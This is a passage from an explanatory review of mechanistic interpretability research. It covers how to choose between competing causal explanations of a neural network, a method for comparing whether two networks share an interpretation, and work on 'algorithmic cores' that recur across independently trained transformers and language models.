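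The simplest reply is to allow only linear maps. In the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, the linear map's score rose during training roughly in line with the model's accuracy, as a measure of what the model has learned should. But Sutter and colleagues say they cannot formally justify preferring linear maps, and other researchers have found variables that networks seem to store nonlinearly. Allowing only linear maps may miss these variables, but a match found with no limit on the map may be meaningless.

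Allowing only linear maps would not guarantee a single explanation either. Two algorithms passed in the XOR network even under the stricter rule that each step be assigned to whole units.

A similar debate about probes ended without agreement. A powerful probe can learn to calculate a quantity itself instead of finding it in the network, so some researchers proposed taking the probe's complexity into account. One could do the same for alignment maps. ARC's surprise accounting would do something similar, because it would count the bits needed to specify an elaborate map against the explanation. The difficulty is deciding how much extra complexity a given gain in accuracy is worth.

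Another option is to use outside knowledge. *Theoretical Linguistics Constrains Hypothesis-Driven Causal Abstraction in Mechanistic Interpretability* proposes limiting the search to structures that linguists recognise, such as rules for combining sounds or building words. This would rule out many arbitrary matches, but a language model might not use linguists' categories.

Requiring the map to work on new inputs is also sensible, as the test with unfamiliar names shows, but it still depends on an assumption about untested inputs. In a discussion of *Small foundational puzzle for causal theories of mechanistic interpretability*, one participant points out that an explanation can match a network on inputs 1 to n and fail on a second network that differs from the first only on input n + 1.

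Méloux and colleagues doubt that simplicity alone can determine which explanation to accept, since it would be odd to reject a completely different explanation just because it uses one more unit. They think requiring an explanation to pass several kinds of test is more promising.

They also consider accepting more than one explanation, provided each is useful for prediction or control. Physicists already do this with the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics, which describe motion in different terms but predict the same results. This works well for Alice and Bob, and also for explanations at different levels of detail, such as the general procedure that may cover both the Clock and the Pizza. It does not work when two explanations predict different results for the same intervention, because at least one must be wrong.

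### Comparing networks without interpreting them

Sun and Toneva treat two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. This lets them ask whether two networks share an interpretation without first choosing a description of it.

They make variants of each network by altering parts that do not affect its performance on the task. They then check whether the network's hidden values are closer to those of its own variant or to those of the other network, allowing for linear transformations. If the two networks share an interpretation, the variant should be closer only about half the time. The score is

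1 − |p + q − 1|,

where p and q are the shares of comparisons in which each network is closer to its own variant. If both shares are ½, the score is 1. If both are ¾, it is ½, and if each network is always closer to its own variant, it is 0.

Alice and Bob's disagreement doesn't affect this score, because both descriptions apply to the same network and the same variants. The method still needs some prior analysis to identify which parts can be altered safely. For GPT-2 and Pythia, Sun and Toneva relied on circuits that other researchers had found.

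They also used the method to compare two tasks within GPT-2, predicting the next token and naming a word's part of speech. The score was 0.48 across all tokens. It was significantly higher for closing brackets and sentence-ending punctuation, which they had expected to depend mostly on grammar, but no higher for articles and prepositions. These results fit their expectation, but nobody knows the correct answer for this comparison.

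Their main experiments never compare a hand-built network with an ordinarily trained one. The same method could compare one of their hand-written list-checking programs with a transformer trained on the same task. A high score would be good evidence that the two work alike, but a low score would be harder to interpret. The trained network might follow the same steps but store the intermediate results in a form that no linear transformation could match to the program's.

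### What independently trained networks share

In *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores*, Schiffman (2026) looks for what stays the same across training runs with different random starts. His method finds directions in a layer's activity that vary a lot across inputs and strongly affect the output. A small set of these directions is a core if the network can do the task with only those directions and fails without them.

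He first trained three one-layer transformers to predict a sequence that moves randomly among four states, with fixed probabilities for each move. The transformers' weights had almost nothing in common, but each transformer had a core of three dimensions out of 64. The cores lay in almost perpendicular directions, yet their values had a correlation of about 0.99 after a linear transformation. Rules fitted to how these values changed from one step to the next also recovered key properties of the true probabilities.

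This is good evidence that the three networks hold the same information, but weaker evidence that they use the same algorithm, because the task requires that information. The best prediction depends only on which of the four states came last, and three numbers are enough to separate four states. A hand-built network that predicted equally well would probably have a similar core.

Cores are more informative for modular addition. Schiffman trained three transformers to add modulo 53. When they began to answer new sums correctly, adding 1 to an input rotated the values in their cores, at frequencies that differed between networks. A rotation needs two dimensions, but the hand-built adder with two ReLU units reduces the sum to a single number before scoring the answers, so a core could distinguish it from the trained networks. It would be much harder to tell the trained networks from one with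 Gromov's hand-chosen waves, or a Clock from a Pizza, because all of these score answers with waves in a + b − c.

The size of a core can also change after a network has learned the task. The modular addition cores grew from about 15 dimensions to 50 when training continued under weight decay, a penalty on large weights. The number of dimensions sufficient for the task stayed about the same, but making the network fail required removing many more. When Schiffman turned off the penalty, the cores stayed small. He explains that spreading the computation over many frequencies keeps the total size of the weights down, so the penalty encourages redundancy.

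In six pretrained language models from four families, Schiffman found that a single direction controlled whether the model chose a singular or plural verb. In one example, "The key next to the cabinets", reversing the activity along this direction lowered the probability of "is" from 0.51 to 0.01 and raised that of "are" from 0.06 to 0.75. Values along the direction correlated at 0.62 to 0.94 between models from different families.

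He also studied the task of completing a sentence with the right name, which needed cores at both the repeated name and the end of the sentence. For each model, he fitted a linear rule that predicts how the second core responds to a change in the first. The rule fitted to a given model explained 77% of the response on average, and a rule fitted to another model explained 60%.

This result may still be compatible with the low score that Sun and Toneva found between GPT-2 and Pythia on the same kind of task. Schiffman did not test Pythia, and models can pass similar information between the same two places while using different attention heads to calculate it. He acknowledges that showing a core to be necessary, sufficient and controllable does not fully describe the mechanism. His main comparisons are all between trained networks, so they do not show whether a hand-built network for the same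 language task would have the same cores.
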